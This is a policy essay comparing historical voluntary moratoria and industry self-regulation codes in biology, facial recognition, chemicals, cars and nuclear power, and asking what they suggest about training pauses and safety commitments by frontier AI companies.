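Everybody seems to have complied with the gene-splicing moratorium. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, recall that it caused widespread consternation among scientists but that all of them observed it. Both helped to organize the process, and Grace, who reaches the same conclusion, relies heavily on the organizers' recollections. No inspector checked, but the field was small, its members knew roughly what the others were working on, and anyone who cheated would have had to reveal it by publishing to get credit for the work.

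The halt was also short. Berg's committee had asked for an international meeting early the next year, so scientists who stopped knew roughly when they could argue their case. About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference center in California in February 1975, seven months after the letter, with sixteen journalists watching. On the last evening a law professor, Roger Dworkin, explained what scientists and their universities might owe if an experiment hurt someone. According to Grace, this frightened the audience and encouraged it to produce recommendations the next day.

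Most of the research resumed, under four levels of precaution matched to the estimated risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) still deferred some experiments, including work with genes from highly dangerous microbes, toxin genes, and cultures of more than ten liters that could make harmful products. In mid-1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, issued guidelines that required airlocks, protective clothing and exit showers for the riskiest permitted work. For some experiments, the NIH also required bacteria so weakened that only one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Some accounts date the end of the moratorium to these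 guidelines instead of the Asilomar meeting, which makes it two years long.

NIH paid for the great majority of this research and could withdraw its money, which gave its guidelines more force than the 1974 letter. Members of Congress introduced sixteen bills to regulate the field, by Cook-Deegan's count, and none passed. Berg and Singer write that one benefit of the scientists' openness was avoiding restrictive legislation. The episode therefore fits the theory that self-restraint can forestall law, though in this case a government agency wrote the guidelines that took the place of legislation.

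The first well-known breach came in 1977, under the guidelines, while several laboratories were racing to copy the gene for insulin. At the University of California, San Francisco, Axel Ullrich copied it using a vector, a piece of DNA that carries a gene into a bacterium. An NIH committee had approved the vector, but the NIH director had not yet certified it. Cook-Deegan, who gives the dates, considers the violation inadvertent. The group learned of its mistake on 1 March, destroyed the bacteria on 19 March and repeated the work with another vector, certified on 18 April. On 23 May its leaders announced their success to the press without mentioning the breach. By October, The Harvard Crimson (1977) reported, scientists in the field were asking how the group had worked so much faster than a team at Harvard. Competitors were well placed to notice because they knew how long the work should take,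 but an NIH official had known about the breach since the spring without the public being told.

The guidelines did not bind private companies. Grace finds that companies followed them anyway, and more rigorously than most universities, because they had strong incentives to do so and more money for safety. Klee, a commentator on biotechnology, argues almost the opposite: that private money freed the young company Genentech from restrictions that held back its academic rivals. Both accounts can be true. Genentech built its insulin gene chemically instead of copying it from human cells, so the strictest rules did not apply to it. The Harvard team had to take its experiment to a high-security laboratory at Porton Down in England, and Genentech won the race. A company can follow the letter of a restriction and still gain on a rival for whom the same restriction is a greater burden.

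Berg and Singer later reported no documented harm to public health from millions of experiments. The early alarm proved largely unfounded, which leaves open the most important question, whether biologists would have kept up the pause for years if the danger had been real. Grace has doubts, because many participants mainly wanted to keep outsiders from regulating them, and several noticed that scientists tended to find everyone's experiments risky except their own. Pollack, who had raised the alarm, admitted that he would probably have explained his worries away if they had threatened his own work.

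### Bird flu, 2012

The next prominent halt in biology began under much more direct pressure. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so it could spread between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for people. On 20 December 2011 the US government asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to publish the teams' conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work (Scientific American, *Scientists Call for 60-Day Suspension of Mutant Flu Research*, 2012). A month later Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced that they would pause such research for 60 days.

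Flu researchers stopped trying to make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals and stopped experiments with live viruses that were already more transmissible, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Flu researchers pause for thought* (2012). Other flu research continued. Fouchier acknowledged that the organizers had worried the government itself might stop the work. CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* quotes him as saying in an interview, "It's a pity that it has come to this." The heads of NIH and its infectious disease institute, which had funded the two controversial studies, praised the decision. The pause was voluntary in much the same sense as OpenAI's restriction of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

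The moratorium was planned for sixty days but lasted a year because governments needed longer to decide which precautions to require. They did not agree. Canada's public health agency called for the highest level of containment for H5N1 viruses that could spread efficiently between people, while a Dutch advisory body accepted an enhanced version of the level below. In October 2012, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka proposed in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* that researchers resume wherever their governments and institutions had approved the work. The wider group did this in January 2013. The people who wanted to restart had therefore also decided when conditions were good enough, and their announcement, *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues, 2013), conceded that the moratorium's aims had been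 met in some countries and were only close to being met in others.

In October 2014, after a series of accidents with dangerous microbes in federal laboratories, the US government imposed a different kind of pause. It stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious, and asked researchers with other funding to stop voluntarily. Researchers had no power to end the funding pause early, and it lasted until December 2017, when the government began to review such proposals one by one.

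But a funder can only withhold its own money. Cook-Deegan describes how research on in vitro fertilization moved to private clinics after the US government stopped supporting it. Congress's technology advisers concluded in 1988 that the government had given up its most direct means of influencing the research. Frontier AI companies rely mainly on investors and customers, so a halt in federal research grants would affect them little.

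### Facial recognition, from June 2020

Companies with products to sell have faced a similar situation with facial recognition software, which compares a face in a photograph or video with a database of known faces. Studies by Joy Buolamwini and Deborah Raji in 2018 and 2019 showed that several commercial systems, including Amazon's Rekognition, were less accurate for women and for people with darker skin. Access Now's *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition* recounts how campaigners and some investors had pressed Amazon for years to stop selling Rekognition to police. Axon, the largest American seller of police body cameras, had publicly opposed the technology in 2019. After a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd on 25 May 2020 and protests spread across the country, three of the largest technology companies acted within four days of each other.

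IBM moved first, on 8 June, when its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told members of Congress in a letter that IBM "no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software" (Axios, *IBM is exiting the face recognition business*, 2020). Peters (2020), in *IBM will no longer offer, develop, or research facial recognition technology*, reported that the company would also stop its research. This made IBM's halt the broadest of the three and the only one that resembled a training pause.

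Amazon followed on 10 June with a statement of two short paragraphs, *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*. The company said the year "might give Congress enough time to implement appropriate rules", and that it would keep serving organizations that look for missing children and trafficking victims. It did not define "police". Reporters asked whether federal agencies such as the FBI counted, and Amazon did not answer, according to an Associated Press story carried by Courthouse News.

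Microsoft announced its position a day later and set a condition instead of a date. Its president, Brad Smith, said it would not sell the technology to US police departments "until we have a national law in place, grounded in human rights" (Vanian, 2020, *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police*). Microsoft had no police departments as facial recognition customers at the time, but within a week the American Civil Liberties Union published emails in which Microsoft staff had tried to interest the federal Drug Enforcement Administration in the software.

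These promises cost the companies very little. Microsoft gave up no existing sales to police, and CNBC reported that facial recognition brought IBM little revenue. The *Washington Post* found in 2019 that the best-known police user of Amazon's Rekognition, the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, paid about $7 a month for its searches. Thorbecke (2020) reported in *Advocacy groups call Amazon's 1-year ban on police use of facial recognition* that some advocacy groups called Amazon's announcement a "public relations stunt". That is a little unfair, since the companies also gave up any police business they might have won later, which Amazon in particular had been seeking, but nobody could see that loss in any company's accounts.

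Smith pointed out the arrangement's weakness when he announced it. If all the responsible companies left the market to others, he said, they would not necessarily help the people they meant to protect. "We need Congress to act, not just tech companies alone," he said, according to Prothom Alo's *Microsoft won't sell facial recognition tech to police*. In *U.S. tech firms are pausing facial recognition, but that creates a problem*, Meyer and Murray (2020) connected the worry to China, whose government had made winning the AI race a national priority. AI companies made nearly the same argument in 2026.

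Specialists such as NEC and Idemia already supplied much of the police market, and none of them joined the halt. Later that June the *New York Times* reported that Detroit police had arrested an innocent man, Robert Williams, after a false match by software that used algorithms from NEC and another specialist, Rank One. In 2021 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed 42 agencies that employ law enforcement officers and found that 20 owned a facial recognition system or used somebody else's. Clearview AI, which searches billions of photographs collected from the internet, told the BBC in 2023 that it had run nearly a million searches for American police. The three companies that halted had few police customers for others to take over, so the supply to police stayed about where it was.

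Congress also passed no facial recognition law in the year that Amazon offered it. In March 2021, IBM wrote to Congress in support of a police reform bill, the George Floyd Justice in Policing Act (IBM, 2021), but the bill stalled in the Senate. Some cities, including Boston and Portland, passed their own facial recognition bans. On 18 May 2021, three weeks before its moratorium ran out, Amazon extended it indefinitely without giving an explanation, according to Computer Weekly. The extension still counts in Amazon's favor, because the deadline had forced the company to decide again in public after anger had cooled, and it chose to keep the restriction.

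### What the three companies did later

Whether IBM kept the commitment in its 2020 letter depends on how its terms are defined. In August 2023 The Verge and the newsroom Liberty Investigates reported that IBM had won a contract worth about $70 million to build a biometric matching system for the British Home Office. The system was to compare fingerprints at first and faces later, for immigration and police work. IBM replied that it had kept its word, because the system was not a general-purpose product and the Home Office would not use it for mass surveillance. That reply is defensible on the letter's wording, but many people who read the headlines in 2020 would have been surprised to find the company building a face-matching system for a government three years later.

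It is less clear whether Amazon kept its moratorium. In January 2024 FedScoop, a government technology news site, reported that the Justice Department's public list of AI projects included Project Tyr, an FBI project with Amazon's Rekognition that was in its "initiation" phase. Rekognition also recognizes objects and text, and neither Amazon nor the department would tell FedScoop whether the FBI was using it on faces. The campaign group S.T.O.P. accused Amazon of breaking its moratorium. Biometric Update's *Amazon's quiet rise as a power broker in police surveillance*, from October 2025, makes the more cautious claim that federal contracts sidestepped the moratorium, and cites critics' complaint that Amazon never disabled the facial recognition feature.

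By then Amazon had written the moratorium into its service terms, which applied it to the use of face comparison by "police departments in connection with criminal investigations". Whether the FBI counts as a police department is debatable, and the public evidence doesn't establish a breach. Outsiders learned of the project three and a half years after the promise, from the customer rather than from Amazon, and they still couldn't tell whether the promise covered it.

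Microsoft's halt has held up best on paper. The company wrote its refusal into the terms for its cloud services, and in 2024 it also barred US police departments from using OpenAI's models for facial recognition through its cloud. The halt was to last until Congress passed a national law, which it has not done, so that condition has never been tested. Such a condition spares a company the awkward renewal that Amazon faced, and gives it a reason to lobby for a law it can accept. Microsoft had supported a Washington State law, signed in March 2020, that allowed police to use facial recognition under certain rules, and a national version would have let the company enter the market respectably.

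The facial recognition moratoria are the closest commercial parallel for AI companies, but they resemble only some of AI companies' measures. Amazon and Microsoft refused a class of customers but kept improving the product, which is closer to a restricted release, or to OpenAI's staged release of its GPT-2 model in 2019, than to a training pause. The stakes were also far smaller, because selling facial recognition to police was a sideline for Amazon, Microsoft and IBM, whereas frontier models are Anthropic's whole business and most of OpenAI's. The disputes at IBM and Amazon concerned words such as "general purpose" and "police". A promise to withhold an AI model from dangerous users, or to stop training "frontier" models, depends on words that are no easier to define.

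### An outsider edits embryos

The halts described so far involved people who agreed to stop, but restraint in heritable gene editing failed because of someone who had not agreed. Heritable, or germ-line, editing changes the DNA of sperm, eggs or embryos in a way that passes to later generations. Scientists had long advised against it. Berg and Singer wrote in 1995 that nobody should consider it without indisputable medical benefit and complete assurance of safety. Germany made it a crime, Britain refused to license it, and in the United States the NIH committee that reviewed gene therapy announced that it "will not at present entertain" proposals. Cook-Deegan admired that wording because it refused proposals without ruling them out permanently.

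After 2012, the tool CRISPR made gene editing cheap and fairly easy. In December 2015, the organizers of an international summit in Washington declared that it would be irresponsible to use gene editing to start a pregnancy until researchers had settled the safety questions and society had reached a broad consensus. The organizers had no list of laboratories that accepted this and no way to check whether laboratories complied. They planned to revisit the subject regularly but set no date for another decision.

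In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter cells, although the girls were not infected and doctors had safer ways to protect them. *MIT Technology Review* had discovered the project just before the announcement, from an entry in a Chinese register of clinical trials. Several American scientists had known of the plan for months, and some had told him it was a mistake, but none had warned the public. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison for practicing medicine illegally.

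Social pressure had worked on Berg, who cared what Pollack and the rest of the field thought. He Jiankui was on the edge of that community and seems to have expected it to applaud him for being first. The calls for restraint had not reduced the recognition he could gain by being first. They also hadn't specified whom people who knew about his plan should tell. An AI company could fill that gap more easily than a scattered profession could, by naming an outside body to which its staff may report a breach.

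He Jiankui's defection did not start a race, however. A Russian biologist, Denis Rebrikov, said in 2019 that he also hoped to edit embryos, but Russia's health ministry called this premature. In *Nature* in March 2019, eighteen scientists and ethicists, including Berg, asked governments to agree to a moratorium for a fixed period, perhaps five years. China made implanting edited embryos a crime from 2021. Most researchers had little to gain from following He Jiankui, because few prospective parents need embryo editing to have a healthy child. Rivals of a frontier AI company would gain a great deal by continuing while it paused. However, few outsiders could defect from an AI halt, because a frontier model requires computing equipment worth billions of dollars, whereas He Jiankui needed only a small team and modest funds.

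### How halts end

| Halt | Planned end | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | A review, expected in early 1975 | Most work resumed after seven months; NIH guidelines followed in 1976 |
| H5N1, 2012 | 60 days | Researchers extended it, then ended it after a year with conditions met in some countries |
| US virus funding, 2014 | A government review | Government replaced it with case-by-case review after three years |
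| IBM, 2020 | None | Still in force as worded; Home Office contract in 2023 |
| Amazon, 2020 | One year | Extended indefinitely in 2021; scope in dispute since 2024 |
| Microsoft, 2020 | A national law | Still in force; no law |
| Gene editing, 2015 | Safety and broad consensus | He Jiankui broke it in 2018; China passed a criminal law |

The two halts with fixed periods, on H5N1 and Rekognition, both ran past their end dates. In each case, the people who had stopped were waiting for governments to act, and governments had not done so by the end date. Ending on time would have meant restarting under press scrutiny with the original problem unsolved. A company that publicly announces an end date may therefore commit itself to a longer halt than it intends, provided people remember the date.

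The recombinant DNA halt was better designed than the flu or facial recognition moratoria. Its organizers said what would happen next and who would discuss it, and they produced graded rules that let most scientists go back to work. Scientists who disliked the moratorium could tolerate it because they could see how it would end. In the flu moratorium, Fouchier and colleagues judged their own case, and nobody could overrule them. An AI company could follow the DNA example by announcing, along with a pause, which safeguards it intends to finish and who will judge whether it has.

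Voluntary halts that last for years seem to last mainly because the people who stop give up little. Amazon and Microsoft have kept their facial recognition halts for more than six years at almost no cost, while the flu researchers, whose careers depended on the work they had stopped, were asking to resume within nine months. This suggests that a company whose revenue depends on having the best model would struggle to sustain a long training pause.

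### Shared funders and shared customers

A skeptic could argue that the scientific cases don't apply to AI. Biologists in the 1970s got most of their money from one agency, published everything they did and competed for prizes, while AI companies compete for the same customers and keep their methods secret. Some of those involved in the earlier episodes agree, at least partly. Grace reports that the astronomer Martin Rees suspects a voluntary consensus would be harder to reach today, because fields are larger and commercial competition is fiercer. Berg thought that publicly funded scientists should find common cause with the public before business interests arrived. A 2025 meeting at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary supports his view. Biosafety Now's *Spineless again* reports that participants agreed to avoid research on "mirror life", bacteria built from mirror-image versions of natural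 molecules, but reached no consensus on AI. Unlike AI, mirror life is not yet a commercial product and may be a decade away.

Incentives did matter, but NIH's role as funder was smaller than the objection implies. NIH did not enforce the 1974 gene-splicing moratorium, and it issued its guidelines two years later. Even companies it did not fund mostly followed them. Publication probably mattered more than funding, because scientists had to reveal their work to benefit from it. An AI company can profit without revealing its work, so it would have to admit outsiders to get the same effect, as Anthropic has begun to do with embedded evaluators.

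Customers, staff and the public can also put shared pressure on competitors. In June 2020, three rival cloud companies changed their facial recognition policies within a week because they all faced the same protests. But protesters, unlike funders, don't check each year whether promises are being kept. In 2024, a trade journalist had to raise the question of what had become of Amazon's promise, after reading a government spreadsheet.

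It is also hard to draw general lessons from famous cases, because failed attempts are less well remembered. Michigan Public (2025) quotes a description of Asilomar as a "mythical sort of event" that people invoke in all sorts of ways. In 1939, a handful of physicists asked their colleagues to stop publishing work on atomic fission so that Germany could not use it. Time's *Doomsday* mentions this episode as the nearest forerunner of Berg's appeal. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway, and the effort collapsed for a time. Nobody has a full list of the proposed halts that were ignored, so it is impossible to say what share succeeds. Even Asilomar's success is open to dispute. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that letting scientists govern themselves may win public acquiescence in the short run but has bred distrust since.

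These few cases show that competitors sometimes stop without a law, as biologists did in 1974, and that a profit-seeking company can renew its promise after public attention fades, as Amazon did. They cannot show how an AI company would behave if restraint threatened its main product and its rivals kept going, because none of the halts put anyone in that position for long. The flu researchers came closest, but their strongest rivals had all signed the same letter.

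## Statistical studies of industry codes

Companies' promises to pollute less are better documented than the moratoria were. Since 1987, American factories have had to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) annual figures for their releases of more than two hundred toxic chemicals, which the EPA publishes in its Toxics Release Inventory. This requirement applies whether or not a factory's owner has signed a voluntary code, so economists can compare companies that signed with companies that didn't.

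### The problem of who joins

A company's reasons for joining a code may also affect how much it pollutes. If it had already planned to replace a dirty process, it may join to get credit for the improvement, and the code will look effective. If it has a bad record and expects trouble, it may join for protection, and the code will look useless or harmful. Economists call this selection bias, and many disputes in this field are about how to remove it.

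One remedy is to compare changes instead of levels. Suppose that members' plants emitted 120 tons on average before the code began and 90 afterward, while non-members' plants went from 100 to 80. Members cut 30 tons, but non-members cut 20 without signing anything, so the code gets credit for only 10. This is a difference-in-differences estimate, and the usual equation for it is

emissions = α + β₁ × member + β₂ × after + β₃ × (member × after)

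where "member" is 1 for plants in the code, "after" is 1 for the years since it began, and both are otherwise 0. In the example α is 100, β₁ is 20, β₂ is −20 and β₃, the effect of the code, is −10. The method assumes that both groups would have cut equally without the code. That is doubtful here, because the members started out dirtier and may have had easier cuts to make.

Researchers therefore often begin by pairing each member with a similar non-member. They estimate every plant's probability of joining from traits such as size and industry, and match plants whose probabilities are close. Griffiths, Wheeler and Wolverton (2016), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Voluntary Programs*, combined this matching with difference-in-differences to study Ohio's Tox-Minus Initiative. In 2007 the state invited 100 of its largest polluters to set their own five-year targets. Forty-four accepted,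 and nine other facilities also joined. Air emissions fell significantly at the invited facilities whether or not they joined. The invitation seems to have mattered more than joining, perhaps because companies took it as a warning. But Ohio had picked these facilities because their emissions were high in 2005, and if that year was unusual for some of them, their emissions might have fallen anyway.

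Matching can't account for unmeasured reasons for joining a code, such as a conscientious chief executive. Economists address these with selection models, which have a separate equation for the decision to join, and with instrumental variables. An instrumental variable affects a plant's pollution only by changing the company's likelihood of joining. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger give the example of Dow Chemical in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution*. Local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey may persuade the whole company to join a code, but it shouldn't directly change what a Dow plant in Louisiana emits.

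Suppose that among plants with a sister plant under pressure, 50% belong to the code and average emissions are 103 tons, while among other plants, 30% belong and average emissions are 100 tons. If the difference in membership is the only reason for the difference in emissions, 20 percentage points more membership raises the average by 3 tons, so membership adds 3 ÷ 0.2, or 15 tons, to a plant's emissions.

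### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favorable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and polls found that most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies. In 1989 the industry's American trade association created the Responsible Care code and required every member to adopt it. The code listed more than 100 management practices but set no limit on emissions. Companies chose their own targets, assessed their own progress and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. A member of the association's board said the approach relied on persuasion rather than force.

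King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) tested the code using data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies. Only 130 of the companies were members in 1990, but they were large and owned about a third of the facilities. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They predicted each facility's emissions from its size and its branch of the industry, and scored it by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

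Large, well-known and relatively dirty companies were the most likely to join. Members then improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, however, the gap was no longer statistically significant, so they were cautious about concluding that the code did harm. Few companies joined or left after 1990, so this test had few changes in membership to compare. Members may also have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully. The industry as a whole began improving faster after 1990, but members improved no faster than before. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have helped mainly by drawing attention to the companies outside it.

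Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution*, used instrumental variables to study 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. They estimated that membership in the industry code raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Plants in the sample were cutting this pollution by about 4% a year, so the increase offset nearly four years of cuts. An earlier version of the study, with 2,735 plants, found no average change in pollution per employee in most of its tests and an increase of 7–9% in several. The size of the harm is uncertain, but neither version found that the code reduced pollution on average.

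These estimates depend on the assumption that what a company does at its plants in one state doesn't affect its plants in another. If Dow develops a cleaner process in New Jersey and copies it in Louisiana, the code is worse than the estimate suggests. If Dow instead moves its dirtiest production to Louisiana, the estimate wrongly attributes the effect of the move to the code. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger checked whether their instruments gave consistent results, which would expose some errors of this kind but not all.

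*Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), by the same two economists, reached a nearly opposite conclusion about accidents. It studied 2,963 plants over the same years and found that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a 69.3% reduction. A matching analysis found a reduction of only 0.66 per 100 plants, though even that was worth an estimated $180 million a year.

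One plausible reason for the contrast is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while a routine legal release mostly harms other people. A code without penalties can still help a company avoid losses it would bear itself. If so, AI companies can be expected to be fairly reliable about protecting their models from theft, which would hurt them directly, and less reliable about giving up a month of progress for the public's benefit.

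### Auditors without penalties

King and Lenox suggested that self-regulation may need explicit sanctions administered by "informed outsiders". The chemical association adopted outside review but not explicit sanctions. In 2002 it announced that independent auditors would have to certify every member. The requirement took effect in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to complete their first audits. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King says that a federal report credited his and Lenox's research with playing a direct role in helping the program to "achieve its promise".

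Later studies don't support that optimism. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that compulsory certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* examined accidents at 1,460 facilities between 1995 and 2010 and also found no significant effect. Because accidents are rare, the second study could have missed a modest improvement, but both results are evidence against a large one.

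The auditors checked that a company had a system for managing its environmental performance and could demonstrate progress, but didn't hold it to any particular level of emissions. An earlier draft of the emissions study, *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), adds that government rules covered 75% of the code's original activities by 2002, up from 13% in 1988, so the code had less left to contribute. Critics also doubted the threat of expulsion, because the association had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

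Certification by auditors has a better record under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. Vidovic and colleagues report that the two most systematic studies of it found larger pollution cuts at certified facilities. Since ISO 14001 doesn't set emission levels either, the lack of a performance standard can't fully explain Responsible Care's poor results. The same problem could arise in AI if an auditor confirms that a company followed a safety policy that restrains it very little.

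### Credit for cuts already made

In 1991 the EPA asked companies to help cut national releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. About 1,300 companies joined the 33/50 Program, and the country reached the 50% goal a year early. But the EPA measured progress from 1988, three years before the program began.

GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1994), a report by Congress's auditors, found that 40% of the reductions up to then came before the program began, and that 26% came from companies that never joined. These shares may overlap, so members' cuts during the program made up between 34% and 60% of the total. Members might have made some of those cuts without the program.

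Economists still disagree about how much the program itself reduced releases. Madhu Khanna and Lisa Damon found in 1999 that members had cut their releases by more than non-members. *Voluntary Pollution Reductions* (Innes and Sam, 2008) cites a later paper that argued this effect disappears after accounting for changes over time that affected members and non-members alike.

Studies of individual plants are also divided. Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, examined 2,034 facilities whose 197 parent companies had all joined the EPA's 33/50 program. They found that facilities that made their own commitment did not reduce releases any more as a result. Bi and Khanna (2012), in *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA’s Voluntary 33/50 Program*, found that participating facilities cut releases significantly faster.

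The choice of comparison may explain the disagreement. Vidovic and Khanna compared facilities only within companies that had joined. They note that an earlier version of Bi and Khanna's study also included facilities of companies that had not joined. If a parent company's promise led all its facilities to improve, Vidovic and Khanna's comparison would miss the effect. If the companies that joined were already improving faster, the wider comparison could overstate the program's effect.

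The EPA did not penalize companies for refusing to join the program or for dropping out. It offered certificates and good publicity, and counted a company as a participant even if only one of its plants took part. The program's record is doubtful except among companies that the EPA had inspected beforehand. Griffiths and colleagues cite several studies in which these companies were more likely both to join and to cut their releases.

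An AI company can also choose a flattering baseline. If its new data center is running six weeks late, a six-week training pause requires no sacrifice. Outsiders would need to know the original schedule to tell whether the company had given anything up.

### The ski resorts' charter

The National Ski Areas Association's environmental charter, Sustainable Slopes, required even less of its members, with no specific standards, outside oversight or sanctions. In *Is Greener Whiter*, Rivera and De Leon (2004) found that western ski areas were more likely to take part if they faced more pressure from government, local environmental groups and public opinion. But participants tended to get lower environmental ratings from outsiders than nonparticipants did. Apparently, companies can respond to pressure by signing a charter and then doing little afterward.

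The ratings are open to objection. They came from a coalition of environmental groups, and the Los Angeles Times' *Ski resorts barely make eco grade* reported that 70% of each grade depended on how much a resort had expanded. Sustainable Slopes, however, dealt with issues such as energy, water and waste. Geraldine Link of the ski association complained in SAM Magazine's *Academics areas differ on Sustainable Slopes* (2004) that the researchers criticized the charter for lacking an independent audit while relying on unaudited data themselves.

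Link's point was reasonable, because a resort that planned to build might join the charter to improve its image and then get a poor grade for building, whatever it did about water. Griffiths and colleagues summarize a follow-up covering the charter's first five years, which found no difference between members and non-members. The evidence that joining brought no visible benefit is therefore stronger than the evidence that members were worse.

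### The European carmakers' target

In 1998 the European carmakers' association promised to cut the average emissions of its members' new cars to 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometer by 2008, a quarter less than in 1995. The Japanese and Korean associations promised the same for 2009. These targets were specific and had deadlines, but they applied to each association's cars as a group, according to DieselNet's *EU*, a guide to the agreements. No single company was therefore answerable for missing them.

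New cars in the European Union emitted an average of 153.5 grams of CO2 per kilometre in 2008, according to the European Parliament's *Air pollution* (2010). The drop from 186 grams in 1995 was about 70% of the promised reduction. The European association missed its own target by 10 grams or more, according to Zemo's *European new car CO2 emissions fell 3.3% in 2008*.

Even the progress carmakers made may owe little to their voluntary commitment. Nearly all the large manufacturers had signed it, so there is no good comparison group. *How Clean are Europe's Cars* (2009), by Transport & Environment, a group that campaigned for binding limits, says carmakers introduced fuel-saving technology in 2008 in response to the coming law, record oil prices and new emissions-based car taxes. It also says the commitment's failure, already clear by 2006, prompted the law.

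The European Union adopted that law in April 2009, eleven years after the promise. It set an average of 130 grams, phased in from 2012 to 2015, and gave each manufacturer its own target, with fines for exceeding it. The official average fell below 130 grams in 2013, although laboratory tests increasingly understated what cars emitted on the road. If the promise helped postpone the law, as the model in which self-regulation forestalls regulation would predict, the public got a weaker measure than it had been offered.

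### The nuclear operators' institute

The best case for self-regulation comes from American nuclear power. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the companies that ran the country's reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff on loan from other operators, inspect and rate each plant about every two years. Chief executives hear one another's ratings at a private meeting, so a poor rating hurts a company's standing among its peers. It also raises the company's insurance premiums, because an insurer that the operators own takes the ratings into account when it sets them.

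INPO also has a government regulator behind it. King and Lenox report that INPO has twice shown its assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which then inspected the plant and in one case ordered a shutdown. They draw on Joseph Rees, who studied INPO in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) and concluded that it had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. Rees called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The book's title refers to operators' fear that an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them.

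INPO had every advantage that Responsible Care lacked, but no study can measure its effect as well, because every operator joined at about the same time and left no nonmembers for comparison. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that this is typical of self-regulation in concentrated industries. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate. INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, which neither INPO nor the commission had noticed.

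AI companies share some of those advantages.

| Condition | Nuclear operators | Frontier AI companies, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Few companies | Yes | Yes |
| Weak competition | Yes, largely because of regulation | No |
| Expert inspection | By peers from other operators | By embedded evaluators at some companies |
| Ratings that affect insurance | Yes | No known equivalent |
| A regulator that can shut them down | Yes, a specialist agency | Partly; the government has forced models off the market but has no specialist licensing agency |
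| Fear that one accident would hurt everyone | Strong | Weaker |

Competition is the most important difference between nuclear power and AI. When INPO began, most American electricity companies had a local monopoly, so an operator that shut a reactor for repairs didn't lose customers to the operator in the next state. It could also lend that operator its best engineers for inspections without giving away a commercial advantage. An AI company that let a rival's engineers examine its unreleased models would reveal what the rival most wanted to know. Independent evaluators avoid this problem, but they don't bring the pressure of being judged by peers.

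The fear that one company's accident will hurt the whole industry is weaker in AI, because trouble at one company can help its rivals. When the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic's two best models in June 2026, its order did not cover other companies' models, so customers who needed a replacement could go to a rival. A disaster on the scale of Three Mile Island might well bring restrictions on the whole industry, and several AI leaders say they expect this. But nuclear operators founded INPO after Three Mile Island, so their example does not show that companies will act on the fear of a future accident.

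Safety also increased profits more directly in nuclear power. A reactor that avoids emergency shutdowns sells more electricity, so plants with good ratings tend to be more profitable. Some AI safety work also helps sales, since customers prefer a model that follows instructions reliably. A training pause doesn't, unless the company uses the time to fix something that customers would have noticed.

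### Sanctions, checks and the threat of law

Together, the studies give little reason to trust a code that has no penalties and lets members judge themselves. Some such codes did help. Responsible Care apparently reduced accidents, but its members did not cut pollution faster than other companies. Adding outside checks is sensible, though the program's later history suggests they achieve little if failing one has no consequences. King argues in a Tuck School of Business article that successful programs combine impartial checks with the threat of regulation or with pressure from outside groups.

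The threat of law has the most consistent support. Griffiths and colleagues describe a program for metal finishers in which this threat helped explain reductions by both members and non-members. The Ohio invitations and the carmakers' progress in 2008 fit the same pattern. An AI company's voluntary restraint is therefore likely to be worth more while Congress is seriously considering a law, and may be worth less if the bills fail.

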